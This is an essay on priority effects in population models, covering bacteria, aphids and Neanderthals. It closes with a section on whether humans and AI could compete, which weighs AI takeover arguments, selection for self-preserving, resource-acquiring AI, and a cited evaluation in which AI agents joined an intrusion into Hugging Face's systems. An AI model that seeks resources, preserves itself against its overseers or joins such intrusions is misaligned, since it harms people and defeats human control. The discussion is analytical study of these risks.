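A group of challengers surrounded by incumbents has a curved border, which puts it at a disadvantage. An individual on a straight border has equal amounts of its own species' land and its rival's around it, but at the edge of a small disc, more than half of the surrounding land belongs to the rival. Relative to its size, the disc therefore loses more individuals across the border than the incumbents' territory does.

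Lequin, Biroli and Scalliet (2026), in *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium*, a preprint, give the correction for species with equal mobility D. If a straight front advances at speed c, the edge of a disc of radius R advances at about

c − D/R

The disc grows if R exceeds the critical radius, D/c, and shrinks if R is smaller. If D is 1 square kilometre per year and c, the speed of a straight front, is 100 metres per year, the critical radius is 10 kilometres. A disc with a radius of 8 kilometres then retreats at its edge by 25 metres per year at first, and faster as it shrinks. A disc with a radius of 12 kilometres advances by about 17 metres per year at first, and faster as it grows. The formula assumes that the species are closely matched and that the disc is much wider than the zone where they mix. When they are less evenly matched, the critical group has blurred edges and its size must be calculated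 numerically.

Only the species that advances along a straight front has a critical radius, above which a group of it can spread. A group of the other species, surrounded by the stronger rival, always shrinks, whatever its size.

The favoured species can win from a local majority, even if it is a tiny minority overall. Suppose a region of 10,000 square kilometres can hold 1,000 incumbents or 200 challengers per square kilometre, with the coefficients and equal growth rates of the recurring example. If everyone mixed, the challenger would need more than 50 individuals per square kilometre, or 500,000 in total. If the critical radius is 10 kilometres, a disc of radius 12 kilometres filled with about 90,000 challengers would be enough. Doubling the size of the region would double the number needed under full mixing, but the disc would still need only about 90,000.

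Strong mutual harm gives an incumbent some extra protection. Lequin and colleagues found that when both competition coefficients are large, almost no individuals of either species remain in the border zone. Few rivals meet there, so the stronger species has less opportunity to use its advantage, the front slows down and the critical radius grows. They cite experiments with engineered yeast strains that show both a critical radius and a thinly populated border zone.

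Lequin and colleagues also studied random fluctuations, which sometimes let a group grow even though it started below the critical radius. For a small disc, the logarithm of this chance is roughly proportional to −(a12 + a21 − 2)/(a12 − a21). The fraction is 2 for coefficients of 1.3 and 1.1, but 12 for 2.3 and 2.1, although both pairs differ by 0.2. If the first group had a one in ten chance of growing, the second would have about one in a million. The team checked their theory by computer simulation, and they present this steep fall as a prediction for microbiologists to test.

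### Toxin producers in liquid and in agar

An older experiment shows how much mixing can matter. In *Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria*, Chao and Levin (1981) grew *Escherichia coli* that make a toxin called colicin together with a strain sensitive to it. The producers grew more slowly. In liquid, where cells and toxin mix, the starting proportions decided the winner. The producers gained on the sensitive strain only if they started as more than about 2% of the cells, and below that share they lost.

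In soft agar, a jelly that holds the cells in place, the producers had the advantage even when they started as rare as one cell in a million. Each cell in the agar grows into a colony of its own descendants. Chao and Levin observed that producer colonies killed the sensitive bacteria around them, leaving a ring with no bacteria. The producers got the food in that ring, which made up for their slower growth. In liquid, any food that the producers free by killing is available to every cell in the flask.

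By the time a colony in agar releases much toxin, it consists of many cells and is already a majority in its own neighbourhood, even though the agar did not change how toxic colicin is or how fast either strain grows. The experiment supports the idea that a local majority can be enough, but it does not test the theory of moving fronts because the colonies did not move through the agar. It also shows that space can remove an incumbent's protection, since a sensitive population that could keep rare producers out of a flask could not do so in agar.

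### Many patches, each with its own founder

Space can also preserve both species. If a region consists of separate patches, such as ponds or flowers, and no individual travels between them, the first species to establish itself in a patch keeps it. Each species then holds some patches, and both survive in the region for as long as their local populations do.

Travel between patches makes this harder. Suppose disturbances regularly empty the patches, three founders drawn at random from the whole region resettle each one, and the species with the most founders takes that patch. A species with 40% of the region's individuals then wins only 35% of the patches. If all patches send out equal numbers of colonists, its share falls to 28% in the next round, then to 20%, 10% and 3%. Founder control within patches therefore leads to founder control across the region.

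Wittmann and Fukami (2018), in *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering*, asked what could stop this. In their model, two species live in very many patches of k individuals each and harm each other, for instance with toxins. An individual's fitness falls by d times the other species' share of its patch, and fitness determines how many of the patch's offspring are its own. The offspring of all patches then mix and resettle at random.

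When a species is very rare in the region, each of its members shares a patch of k individuals with k − 1 rivals. It loses d·(k − 1)/k of its fitness, while each of those rivals loses only d/k because it faces one competitor from the rare species. The rare species therefore declines if k is greater than two. Even if the species differ in strength, Wittmann and Fukami show that both could recover from rarity only if k were below two, and a patch with fewer than two individuals has no competition.

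Evolution can change this. Wittmann and Fukami added a second type to each species that resists the rival's toxin but pays a fitness cost, c, for doing so. When a species is common, its members mostly meet their own kind, so resistance is a waste and the sensitive type takes over. The rare species then has an opening, because its resistant members suffer little while they harm rivals that have lost their defences. They increase if

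d > k·c + e·(k − 1)

where d is the harm parameter for sensitive individuals and e is the smaller one for resistant individuals.

If d is 0.5, c is 0.05 and resistance is complete (e = 0), the rare species recovers in patches of fewer than ten individuals. With four per patch, its resistant members have a fitness of 0.95 and their sensitive neighbours 0.875. With twenty per patch, the neighbours' fitness rises to 0.975, because one toxin producer among twenty does little harm, and the rare species declines again. This kind of coexistence therefore needs small patches, effective resistance that lowers fitness only slightly, and toxins that seriously harm individuals without resistance. Infrequent travel between patches also helps.

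When the condition fails, a rare species can sometimes still recover if it starts above a critical fraction of the whole region, because its members then often share patches with each other and face fewer rivals. Below that fraction it disappears, so starting numbers across the region decide the outcome again.

Wittmann and Fukami assumed that all patches are alike, but they describe a 2004 model by Jonathan Shurin and colleagues in which patches differ in their supply of two resources. When patches differ, some can serve as refuges, where one species wins whatever the starting numbers. Colonists from each species' refuges keep arriving in the patches under founder control, where starting numbers decide the winner. Neither species dies out in the region as long as both kinds of refuge remain.

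## How can an established population lose its hold?

An incumbent under founder control can lose its place in two ways. A temporary shock can push the population sizes to the challenger's side of the separatrix. A lasting change in conditions can move the separatrix itself, and a large enough change removes the stable state in which the incumbent holds its place. *Alternative stable states, nonlinear behavior, and predictability of microbiome dynamics* uses this distinction. The study kept microbes under unchanged conditions for 110 days, so it attributed abrupt shifts between communities to disturbances in population density. It reserved the term "regime shift" for cases where a changed environment rearranges the stable states.

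### A shock to the numbers

In the recurring example, where a12 = 3, a21 = 1.5 and the growth rates are equal, the challenger wins if the fraction of its capacity it has filled is more than 0.25 times the incumbent's. If 20 challengers, a tenth of their capacity of 200, arrive among 1,000 incumbents at full capacity, the ratio is 0.10 and the challengers die out. But if a disease first kills 700 incumbents and no challengers, the ratio rises to 0.33 and the challenger wins.

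The incumbents' loss isn't obvious at first. In a numerical solution of the equations, they recover from 300 to about 440 in the first two and a half units of time, while the challengers increase from 20 to only 38. The incumbents then decline to zero.

A disease that killed 70% of both populations would leave the ratio at 0.10, and the incumbent would recover fully. With equal growth rates, then, only a shock that hits the incumbent harder can displace it. (A faster-growing challenger can profit from equal losses too, because it regrows first.)

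The incumbents do not recover when the disease ends, because both stable states exist under the same conditions and differ only in numbers. Returning the missing 700 incumbents could still save the population, but only within a little under five units of time. After that, there are too many challengers for 700 to be enough. Once the challengers fill the place, the ratio of challengers to incumbents falls below 0.25 only if more than 4,000 incumbents arrive, four times as many as the place can support. *Emergence of alternative stable states in microbial communities undergoing horizontal gene transfer* and much of the literature use the term hysteresis for this persistence of a new state after the disturbance has ended.

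### A switch by an invader that disappeared

*Transient invaders can induce shifts between alternative stable states of microbial communities* (Amor, Ratzke and Gore, 2020) describes an experiment that caused such a switch. It used the two bacteria from Ratzke and Gore's acidity experiments, the acid-making *Lactobacillus plantarum* and the alkali-making *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*. Every day the researchers diluted the cultures into fresh medium and added a few cells of both species. Whichever species dominated kept its place despite these additions, so both states could withstand small disturbances.

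They then mixed the bacteria at 95 parts *L. plantarum* to 5 parts *C. ammoniagenes* and let the cultures settle for two days. On the third day they added one dose of another species. Of the seven species they tried, only *Bacillus cereus* established itself. *Pseudomonas chlororaphis* fell below the detection limit within 48 hours, but *C. ammoniagenes* became dominant and remained so. *Pseudomonas aurantiaca* caused the same switch. *Serratia marcescens* caused the opposite switch, to *L. plantarum*, in cultures that *C. ammoniagenes* dominated. The other three failed invaders caused no switch.

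The invader caused the switch by changing the pH of the medium. Before the invasion, the pH fell from 6.5 to 3.7 each day. Afterwards it rose to about 9.2 each day, even when the invader was gone. *P. chlororaphis* can grow in the acid that *L. plantarum* produces, but it makes the medium so alkaline that it stops its own growth, and *C. ammoniagenes* grows best in those alkaline conditions. To test whether the pH change was enough without the invader, Amor and colleagues moved cells into alkaline medium for a single day. Cultures dominated by *L. plantarum* switched to *C. ammoniagenes*, but cultures already dominated by *C. ammoniagenes* did not.

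Fresh medium started each day at pH 6.5, so most of the change must have carried over from one day to the next in the mixture of cells. After one alkaline day, *C. ammoniagenes* was numerous enough to make the following days alkaline itself. The invader worked by changing the environment, but that change was temporary, so the switch fits the first route.

According to Amor and colleagues' model, a transient invader needs to grow fast in the existing acidity, change it strongly, and grow poorly at the new level. *Pseudomonas veronii* also makes its medium alkaline, but it grows more slowly and failed to cause a switch. The model predicted that a minimum dose of the invader is needed, and an experiment confirmed this. A species can therefore need a minimum starting population to dislodge the incumbent even when it cannot take the incumbent's place.

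The team repeated the test with bacteria from a lawn in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Cultures from the same soil sample settled into different communities. Two of these, one dominated by *Bacillus* and the other by *Pantoea*, each resisted migrants from the other. The invader *P. chlororaphis* switched the *Bacillus* community to the *Pantoea* one in all four cultures that received it, then died out. No invader caused the reverse switch, so the two states were not equally well protected.

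Amor and colleagues suggest that such switches may not be rare, since three of six failed invaders caused them in the laboratory pair and two of six did so in the soil communities. These fractions probably don't show how common switches are in nature, because the laboratory pair competes through acidity and every invader tested on it also changed the acidity. Something similar may happen with larger animals. MIT News' *How transient invaders can transform an ecosystem* mentions reindeer that strip an island of so much forest that they can no longer live there.

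### A lasting rise in deaths

The second route is through steady losses rather than a sudden one. Suppose hunters kill incumbents at a constant rate D per head and leave the challengers alone. In the recurring example, the incumbents then settle at 1,000·(1 − D/r1). A few challengers can grow among them if 1.5·(1 − D/r1) is below one, meaning D exceeds a third of r1.

| Hunting rate, as a share of r1 | Incumbents when alone | Saddle point: incumbents, challengers | Can a few challengers invade? |
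|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 571, 29 | No |
| 0.2 | 800 | 629, 11 | No |
| 0.3 | 700 | 657, 3 | No |
| 0.4 | 600 | None | Yes |

As hunting increases, the saddle point moves towards the state with only incumbents, so smaller and smaller disturbances are enough to displace them. At a hunting rate of one third, the two points meet and the incumbent-only state stops being stable. There are still 667 incumbents at that moment, and they would persist indefinitely without challengers, so a census would give little warning.

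If hunting stops after the challengers have taken over, the incumbents don't return, because a few incumbents among 200 challengers have a growth rate of r1·(1 − 3), which is strongly negative. They could return only if hunters killed challengers at more than two thirds of the challengers' growth rate, twice the rate that removed the incumbents' protection. If hunting stops before the numbers have crossed the separatrix for normal conditions, the incumbents recover as they would from a small shock.

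Deaths in every established species can make coexistence possible. Schreiber proved that any number of founder-controlled species can coexist if each has its own specialist predator and the predators' death rates are low enough. A predator with a low death rate can live on few prey, so it keeps its prey scarce, which leaves room for the other competitors. Every species needs such a predator. If one predator disappears from the full community, its prey grows to capacity and drives all the other competitors extinct, regardless of each species' numbers before the loss.

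### A lasting change in the environment

A changed environment can have the same effect without killing any individuals. In the earlier example where faster growth also raises the carrying capacity, starting numbers determine the winner only while r2/r1 is between 1/3 and 1.5. If warmer years raise the ratio from 1 to 1.6, any number of challengers can take over. When the ratio returns to 1, founder control returns, but the challenger is now the established species. The weather alone would bring back the former incumbent only if it pushed the ratio below 1/3 and some of the former incumbents had survived somewhere.

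Real communities can also get stuck in this way through mechanisms other than mutual harm. *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* reports experiments and a model with three common gut bacteria. Alternative states arose because cells of the same species switched between different ways of living, and a temporary disturbance was enough to move the community from one state to another.

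A rapid takeover is weak evidence that a place had two stable states. *Are rapid transitions between invasive and native species caused by alternative stable states* examines lakes in northern Wisconsin, including Trout Lake, where invading rusty crayfish quickly replaced native sunfish as the dominant species. According to the paper, such transitions can also occur when the feedbacks are too weak to produce two stable states. A better test is to restore the old conditions while some of the old species remain. If that species recovers from low numbers, the newcomer did not have founder control under those conditions.

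### A minimum viable density

In the cases so far, the incumbent could grow from small numbers in an empty place. If it instead needs a minimum density to survive, it can lose to a challenger it would otherwise always exclude.

Banerjee, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Two species competition with a "non-smooth" Allee mechanism*, studied this in soybean aphids, an insect pest in North America. One type, called virulent, can live on soybeans bred to resist aphids. The avirulent type can't, but it is more abundant and usually does better on ordinary soybeans. In an experiment, eight adult aphids were enough to start a colony on a young plant. After ten days on ordinary, unflooded soybeans, there were on average 813 avirulent aphids per plant and 617 virulent ones. Flooding narrowed this gap by cutting the number of avirulent aphids by 28%, and it cut their number by 44% on resistant soybeans.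 It had no significant effect on the virulent type.

Their model adds a loss to one population that grows more severe per head as the population shrinks. With the avirulent aphids as the incumbent, and growth rate and capacity both set to one, the equation is

du/dt = u·(q − c·(1 − q)·u^(p − 1) − u − a12·v)

Here q is 1 without flooding and falls towards 0 as flooding gets worse. The strength and shape of the extra loss are set by c and p, where p is between 0 and 1. Because p − 1 is negative, the loss per head becomes very large when u is very small. A population below the minimum disappears in a finite time, whereas in the ordinary equations it only approaches zero.

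If a12 = 0.8 and a21 = 1.5, the incumbent wins from any start without flooding. With flooding at q = 0.9, c = 1 and p = 0.5, a few incumbents can no longer grow among a full challenger population, because their growth rate is at most 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.1/√u, which is negative. Flooding also lowers the full incumbent population to 79% of its former size, which reduces its effect on a few challengers from 1.5 to 1.18. That is still above one, so the challengers cannot grow from small numbers either, and starting numbers decide the winner. If a21 were 1.2, the effect would fall to 0.94 and the challenger would win from any start.

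Banerjee and colleagues report both results, a dependence on starting numbers and a reversal of the winner. They confusingly describe the population with the minimum as the weaker competitor. In their equations the extra loss can only hurt the population that suffers it, so the winner can reverse only if that population would have won without the loss.

The experiment is evidence that the two types respond differently to flooding. It doesn't establish the minimum, because each plant started with the same number of aphids, and Banerjee and colleagues say the exact threshold is unknown.

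### Evolution on either side

A challenger could also escape founder control by evolving. A mutant with a21 below one could invade from any starting number, apart from bad luck. But a challenger that starts below the threshold leaves few descendants in which the mutation could occur. If each challenger gives birth once per unit of time and dies 1.5 times as fast, a group of 20 produces about 40 births before dying out. If one birth in a million carries the right mutation, only about one in 25,000 such groups would produce it. A thousand incumbents with the same birth rate have 40 births in 0.04 units of time. Repeated arrivals give the challenger more chances, but the incumbent has far more opportunities to adapt in the meantime.

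A resident population that adapts faster than newcomers can shut them out even without founder control. Wong and Good (2026), in *Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations*, modelled microbes that compete for two foods in a well-mixed vessel. Some mutations change how a cell divides its effort between the foods, and others improve its uptake of both. If mutations are rare, a mutant that specialises in the underused food can invade and then coexist with the resident.

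It became harder for a newcomer to establish itself in a population of a billion cells. At the mutation rate in Wong and Good's simulations, a population that size produces about ten generally beneficial mutations per generation, while a new lineage of 100,000 cells produces about one every thousand generations. The resident improves while the newcomer is still rare, so the newcomer's advantage shrinks. To succeed, the newcomer has to arise in an unusually fit cell or acquire further beneficial mutations quickly. The newcomers that succeeded also ended up with less than the 50% share they would have reached under slow evolution.

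Wong and Good call this a priority effect, but it comes from differences in the supply of mutations, and no species in their model harms another more than itself. The result is also theoretical. eLife published it as a reviewed preprint that Wong and Good had not yet revised, and the journal's editors found the modelling convincing overall but thought the assumptions needed clarification.

Rapid evolution can harm the resident. Gore told MIT News that faster-growing mutants can spread through a population even if their waste ruins the environment for every member. A resident that relies on conditions it maintains could therefore lose its place through its own evolution. Wittmann and Fukami's model has a milder version of this, in which a common species loses its resistance to a rare rival's toxin because the resistance lowers its fitness.

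### Neanderthals and modern humans

The Neanderthals are perhaps the most discussed case of an established population that lost its hold. According to Stanford News (2016), they reached Europe 350,000 to 600,000 years ago, and modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals were gone within roughly 5,000 years of that arrival. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological finds with climate simulations and concluded that the two groups used similar niches, which makes competition plausible.

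*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) examines whether a small group of modern humans could have displaced a larger resident population through culture. The model extends the Lotka–Volterra equations by giving each population a culture level, which can stand for the number or sophistication of its tools. A larger population produces more innovations, which raise its culture level, and a higher culture level raises its carrying capacity. Even without a rival, this feedback gives each population two stable states, one small with a low culture level and the other large with a high one.

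*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* by Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) describes a later version of the model that is easier to follow. It measures culture by the number of skilled individuals. Newborns copy a random member of their own population, skilled people sometimes lose their skill, and unskilled people sometimes acquire it by innovation. The carrying capacity jumps from a low to a high value once there are enough skilled people.

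A hypothetical region can support 400 Neanderthals or 400 modern humans at the low level, and 1,000 of either at the high level. A population needs 300 skilled people to reach the high level. In the long run, half of any population is skilled, and each rival counts as half a member of one's own population. The region starts with 400 Neanderthals, 200 of them skilled, so they are at the low level. Then 350 modern humans arrive, all skilled.

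The newcomers have enough skilled people for the high capacity. Their growth rate per head is 1 − (350 + 0.5·400)/1,000 = 0.45 of its intrinsic value, while the Neanderthals' is 1 − (400 + 0.5·350)/400 = −0.44. If skills fade slowly, the newcomers pass 600 people before half of them are unskilled, so they always have the 300 skilled people they need. They reach 1,000 and the Neanderthals die out. If skills fade much faster than the population grows, the newcomers fall below 300 skilled people almost at once, and their capacity drops to the low value. The two populations end up sharing the region, with about 267 people each.

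This agrees with the 2016 paper, in which Gilpin and colleagues found that a smaller group is more likely to exclude a larger one when population grows faster than culture changes. It is also more likely to do so when the competition coefficients depend on the difference in culture too, so that each member of the more advanced population does more harm to the other population. Modern humans did not have to be better learners to displace the other population, because a difference in culture between equally able populations could be enough.

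The example has no founder control in the strict sense, because each person harms their own kind twice as much as the other kind. At equal culture levels, both scaled coefficients are 0.5 and the populations coexist. If the newcomers have a higher culture level, their effect on the residents rises to 0.5·1,000/400 = 1.25, and the residents' effect on them falls to 0.2. If the Neanderthals had reached the high level first, a few newcomers at the low level would have faced the coefficient of 1.25 and failed. The model therefore explains the replacement only if the Neanderthals were at a lower level when modern humans arrived.

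Many archaeologists believe modern humans had an advantage over Neanderthals in cognition or technology, but others dispute it. Wakano and colleagues cite critics who see no substantial difference in the archaeological record and think modern humans simply outnumbered the Neanderthals. The critics leave the larger numbers unexplained. The model can explain them, but only if there was some difference in culture.

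Another objection to the link between population size and culture is that, among the hunter-gatherers ethnographers have studied, larger populations do not have more types of tools. Wakano and colleagues reply that these populations may all be near the same one of the two stable states, in which case they need not show a correlation. This reply is consistent with the model but makes it harder to test, because the data would need to include populations in both states.

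The 2018 version leaves out any exchange of genes or skills between the species. Interbreeding certainly happened, but whether Neanderthals copied modern humans' tools is disputed. Copying would affect the result more, because residents who learned the newcomers' skills could also reach the high capacity. In the example, if both populations reached it, they could coexist at about 667 each.

Others doubt that competition is needed to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, started from evidence that Neanderthal populations were already small before modern humans came. In their models, inbreeding, the difficulties of life at low density and chance might have been enough to cause the extinction, even if the two species had been identical in cognition and culture. If so, the Neanderthals were not firmly established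 when modern humans arrived.

The evidence on Neanderthal numbers is mixed. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* describes a population that shrank while its suitable territory stayed the same or grew, and suggests that the remaining groups became cut off from one another. Wakano and colleagues cite archaeological work suggesting that Neanderthals repeatedly recovered from cold periods and that, in Germany at least, they may have been most numerous just before modern humans arrived. Both may be true, since the population could have peaked locally while declining across Europe as a whole.

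In simulations by the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, only competition reproduced the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance, while abrupt climate shifts and interbreeding did not, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*. This supports the starting assumption of Gilpin and colleagues but not the specific feedback between culture and population size, because a simple competitive advantage could produce the same disappearance. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* questions how rapid and simple the replacement was, and links the length of coexistence to how many large herbivores a region could support.

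In the spatial version of the model, modern humans can spread in two waves. The first is sparse, with few skilled people, and advances because competition between the species is weak enough for both to live in the same place. A second wave, driven by a difference in culture, may later replace the Neanderthals. Archaeologists could easily miss the first wave, since sparse groups with few skilled toolmakers leave little behind. By the time modern humans become visible in a region's archaeological record, the Neanderthals may already be losing their hold on it.

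## Do humans and AI systems meet the conditions of the model?

Humans and AI systems don't currently meet the conditions for founder control, which would require an established human population to make a small AI population shrink. AI has instead grown from almost nothing in a world full of people, because people build and power the machines it runs on. Whether the two could ever harm each other enough for the model to apply depends on how long AI stays dependent on people and on what the terms in the equations stand for.

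### What the terms could mean for AI

Humans are the incumbent, species 1, and AI systems are the challenger, species 2. The size of the AI population could mean the number of running copies, the computing power they use, or the share of the world's resources they control.

The obvious AI counterpart of an individual is a copy of a model, but models differ greatly in size. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) therefore defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A copy of a larger model counts as several instances.

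Changing the unit doesn't change the scaled coefficients, but a change in efficiency might. If engineers halve the computing power a model needs, the same chips run twice as many copies, so K2 doubles. If AI harms people only by using electricity, each copy does half as much harm, so α12 halves and a12 = α12·K2/K1 stays the same. If each copy does harm through its work, for instance by replacing a worker, α12 doesn't change and a12 doubles.

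Shares of resources are a poor measure because they must add up to one, so any gain in AI's share is a loss in the human share, even if both have more electricity or income than before. The human count could be the number of people or the amount of resources they control. Much of the worry about AI concerns control, and humans could lose control of a great deal without any fall in their numbers.

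Of the model's parameters, the intrinsic growth rate fits AI worst. It is how fast a species grows when the other is absent, and without people today's AI population would shrink, because nobody would run the power stations or replace failed chips. The rate could be defined more loosely as AI's growth when people supply everything it needs and don't oppose it. That rate is positive, but it includes the other species' help. It also combines copying a model onto a free chip with making another chip, which takes far longer.

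In the short run, AI's carrying capacity, K2, is the number of copies that existing chips and electricity can run. Over several years, it grows with investment. In Lo and Zhao's model, instances earn revenue and attention that finance further instances, and there is no fixed ceiling. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, K2 is a constant set by the environment. For AI, it depends on what people buy, build and permit, so humans (species 1) partly determine the capacity of AI (species 2).

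Crowding among copies fits much better. Once the chips are full, another copy can run only if an existing one stops. Copies of the same AI model also have the same weights (the numbers that are set in training and define the model) and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault can hit all of them at once, however many there are. The crowding term leaves out this weakness.

### The two halves of the condition

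The first half of the condition is that humans must suppress AI more than AI copies suppress one another. In scaled terms, a21 must exceed one, so that a few AI instances among a full human population would dwindle. In *Governance of Technological Transition*, Wang and Hu (2026) collected figures for China that point the other way. Between 2016 and 2023, the AI market grew from 15 billion to 214 billion yuan, while the total urban wage bill grew from 22,770 billion to 44,650 billion. AI was tiny next to the human economy throughout, yet it grew fourteenfold while wages nearly doubled. AI therefore invaded successfully when rare, so a21 was below one, and it may well have been negative, meaning that people helped AI to grow.

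People could suppress AI far more than they do, by cutting off its electricity or refusing to buy chips. But founder control protects an incumbent against newcomers that are still scarce, and people have helped AI through that stage. If people turned against AI only once it was common, each person's effect on each AI system would increase with the number of systems, whereas the Lotka–Volterra equations treat that effect as constant.

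The second half requires a12 to exceed one, so that AI at its capacity, K2, would make a small human population shrink. No such effect is visible now, but the harm grows with K2, which has been rising quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the Earth can support 10 billion people, that one AI copy holds back human growth as much as a hundredth of a person would, and that one person holds back AI growth as much as 200 copies would.

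| Room for AI copies (K2) | a12 | a21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 0.5 | 4.0 | Humans win from any start |
| 1.5 trillion | 1.5 | 1.33 | Founder control |
| 3 trillion | 3.0 | 0.67 | AI wins from any start |

Founder control holds while K2, the room for AI, is between 1 and 2 trillion. The upper limit is always α12·α21 times the lower one. That product is two here, so if K2 doubled every year, starting numbers would matter for only one year. If the product were below one, there would be a period of coexistence instead of founder control. If K2 keeps growing, founder control could only be temporary, unless the product were enormous.

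If humans and AI competed only for electricity, the product would be exactly one. With two resources, the product can exceed one, as founder control requires, only if at least one side uses up a lot of a resource that its rival needs more. People depend mainly on food, land, water and air, while AI depends on chips and electricity. Each mostly uses up what limits its own growth, and that pattern favours coexistence. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, makes a similar point while looking for a niche for humans, noting that people need oxygen and organic food and machines don't.

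Data centres and solar farms on farmland would weaken that separation, but harm on the scale that founder control requires would more likely come from interference, as it does in bacteria that make toxins. People would have to shut AI systems down wherever they appeared, and AI systems would have to sabotage what people live on.

### Competition or mutualism?

Most people who argue about this expect either that AI would beat humans or that the two would help each other, and neither outcome is founder control.

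The case for competition often takes the form of the "second species" argument, which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out in three steps. First, humans control the world, and have driven other animals extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. Second, if another "species" with greater abilities appeared, humans would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value. Third, AI will become that species. On this argument, the challenger in the model wins from any starting point, so a head start gives no protection.

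AI Impacts lists three objections to the idea that greater intelligence brings dominance. First, this isn't generally true among animals, since elephants are much cleverer than moths but haven't dominated them in any obvious sense. Second, "cognitive abilities" is a vague term, and calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate them. Third, humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them communicate and store what they know. The first two are good objections to a general law. The third is not very reassuring, because AI systems can also exchange and store information.

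Another argument relies on natural selection. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks examined in 2023 how competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. The argument does not assume hostile intent. Developers produce many varieties of AI, and the ones that spread are those that help their owners win customers or wars. Owners who delegate more decisions, with looser constraints, get ahead of cautious ones, and small advantages add up quickly because AI generations are short. Less considerate systems can therefore outgrow a considerate one built by a careful developer.

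The Scientific American article describes two hypothetical states run by AI in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure. The other spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology, so it grows more powerful and might eventually take over the first and dispense with its own humans. The AI-run states compete with each other, and people suffer as a side effect. In the equations, this would be a harm per copy, α12, that keeps rising as selection goes on.

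Some researchers dispute that humans and AI compete at all. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues deny that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. Plants may have helped cause the Late Devonian mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, and many of the victims were probably more intelligent than plants. When one species wipes out another, they write, it does so by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment, and AI does none of these on its own. People supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this dependence and want to preserve humanity, so they think mutualism is far more likely than competition.

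They allow one exception. If mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics connecting them were all automated, an AI might decide that it no longer needed humans. They think this is a long way off because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they regard each step towards it as a chance for people to intervene.

So the disagreement is largely about how long the dependence will last and what it achieves in the meantime. I think three replies weigh against the essay's optimism.

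First, a checkpoint helps only if somebody stops there, and a company or state racing a rival has a reason to continue. Second, Lo and Zhao show that AI's dependence on people doesn't by itself favour helpful models. If one family of AI models helps people thrive, every other family benefits too, but only the helpful one bears the burden of helping. Third, AI systems can already do harm while they depend on people. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which relied on people for all their chips, took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

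Another argument against competition does not depend on AI needing people. According to *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, powerful groups with conflicting goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops, mostly swim away from jellyfish, and ignore plankton. Destroying a rival also gets harder as the survivors become desperate and fight back. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humans, but also easier to avoid them or find its own energy, so the essay finds no reason to expect catastrophe to become relatively more likely. It acknowledges that indifference can be lethal, as human indifference has been for many rainforest species.

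The sample is biased because counting relationships between living species leaves out the pairs in which one has already eliminated the other. The same bias makes founder control hard to find in field surveys. Most of the pairs that are counted also hardly interact. Humans and plankton, for example, don't compete for land or electricity, so how humans treat plankton is a weak guide to what happens between two populations that do.

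### Two models in which AI depends on people

Lo and Zhao's model comes closest to addressing incumbency. Each AI instance either spends all its resources on making more instances or gives up a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour aligned. Each lineage, or family of models, passes on a share f, the proportion of its instances that are aligned.

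In each AI generation there is a probability p that a shock strikes every instance of a lineage together. Instances then need restoring. People can do it, with capacity hH, and the lineage may be able to do some of it alone, with capacity hA. People try to restore the instances that helped them and judge correctly with probability s. If restoration is the only thing people offer, natural selection favours the share

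f = p/c − (1 − p)·[(1 − s) + hA/hH]/(2s − 1)

or zero when the formula gives a negative number, and one when it gives more than one. Aligned behaviour works as insurance. It costs a little in every normal generation and pays off after a shock. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, perfect judgement and no self-repair, selection favours f = 0.2. Once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about a fifth of what people provide, the insurance isn't worth its price and f falls to zero.

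Human growth per generation is

g + E·[f·b − (1 − f)·d]

where g is growth without AI, E is exposure, which rises with the number of AI instances per person, b is the benefit from aligned behaviour, and d is the damage from the rest. The same AI population therefore helps people if f is high and harms them if f is low.

Lo and Zhao first suppose that AI can't restore itself at all, that people's capacity to restore it falls to zero as their population does, and that exposure has an upper limit. Under these assumptions, AI cannot drive the human population to zero. In their simulation, AI grows while humans decline. With fewer people left to repair it, AI loses more to the next shocks and collapses. Humans then recover, and AI starts to grow again. This protects humans, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum human population. The model allows any fraction of a person, so a real population could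 die out at a low point from which the modeled one recovers.

The outcome changes if AI can recover and grow faster than humans without human help. More people then means more restoration, which favours a higher f and lets human numbers grow further, while fewer people means the reverse. In one simulated run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI. By the fourth generation f had passed 0.32, the level humans needed in that example, and both populations kept growing. Another run with the same start and parameters had only one early shock. AI became abundant before f was high enough, and human numbers fell towards zero. Humans reached the good outcome within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 random shock sequences from that start.

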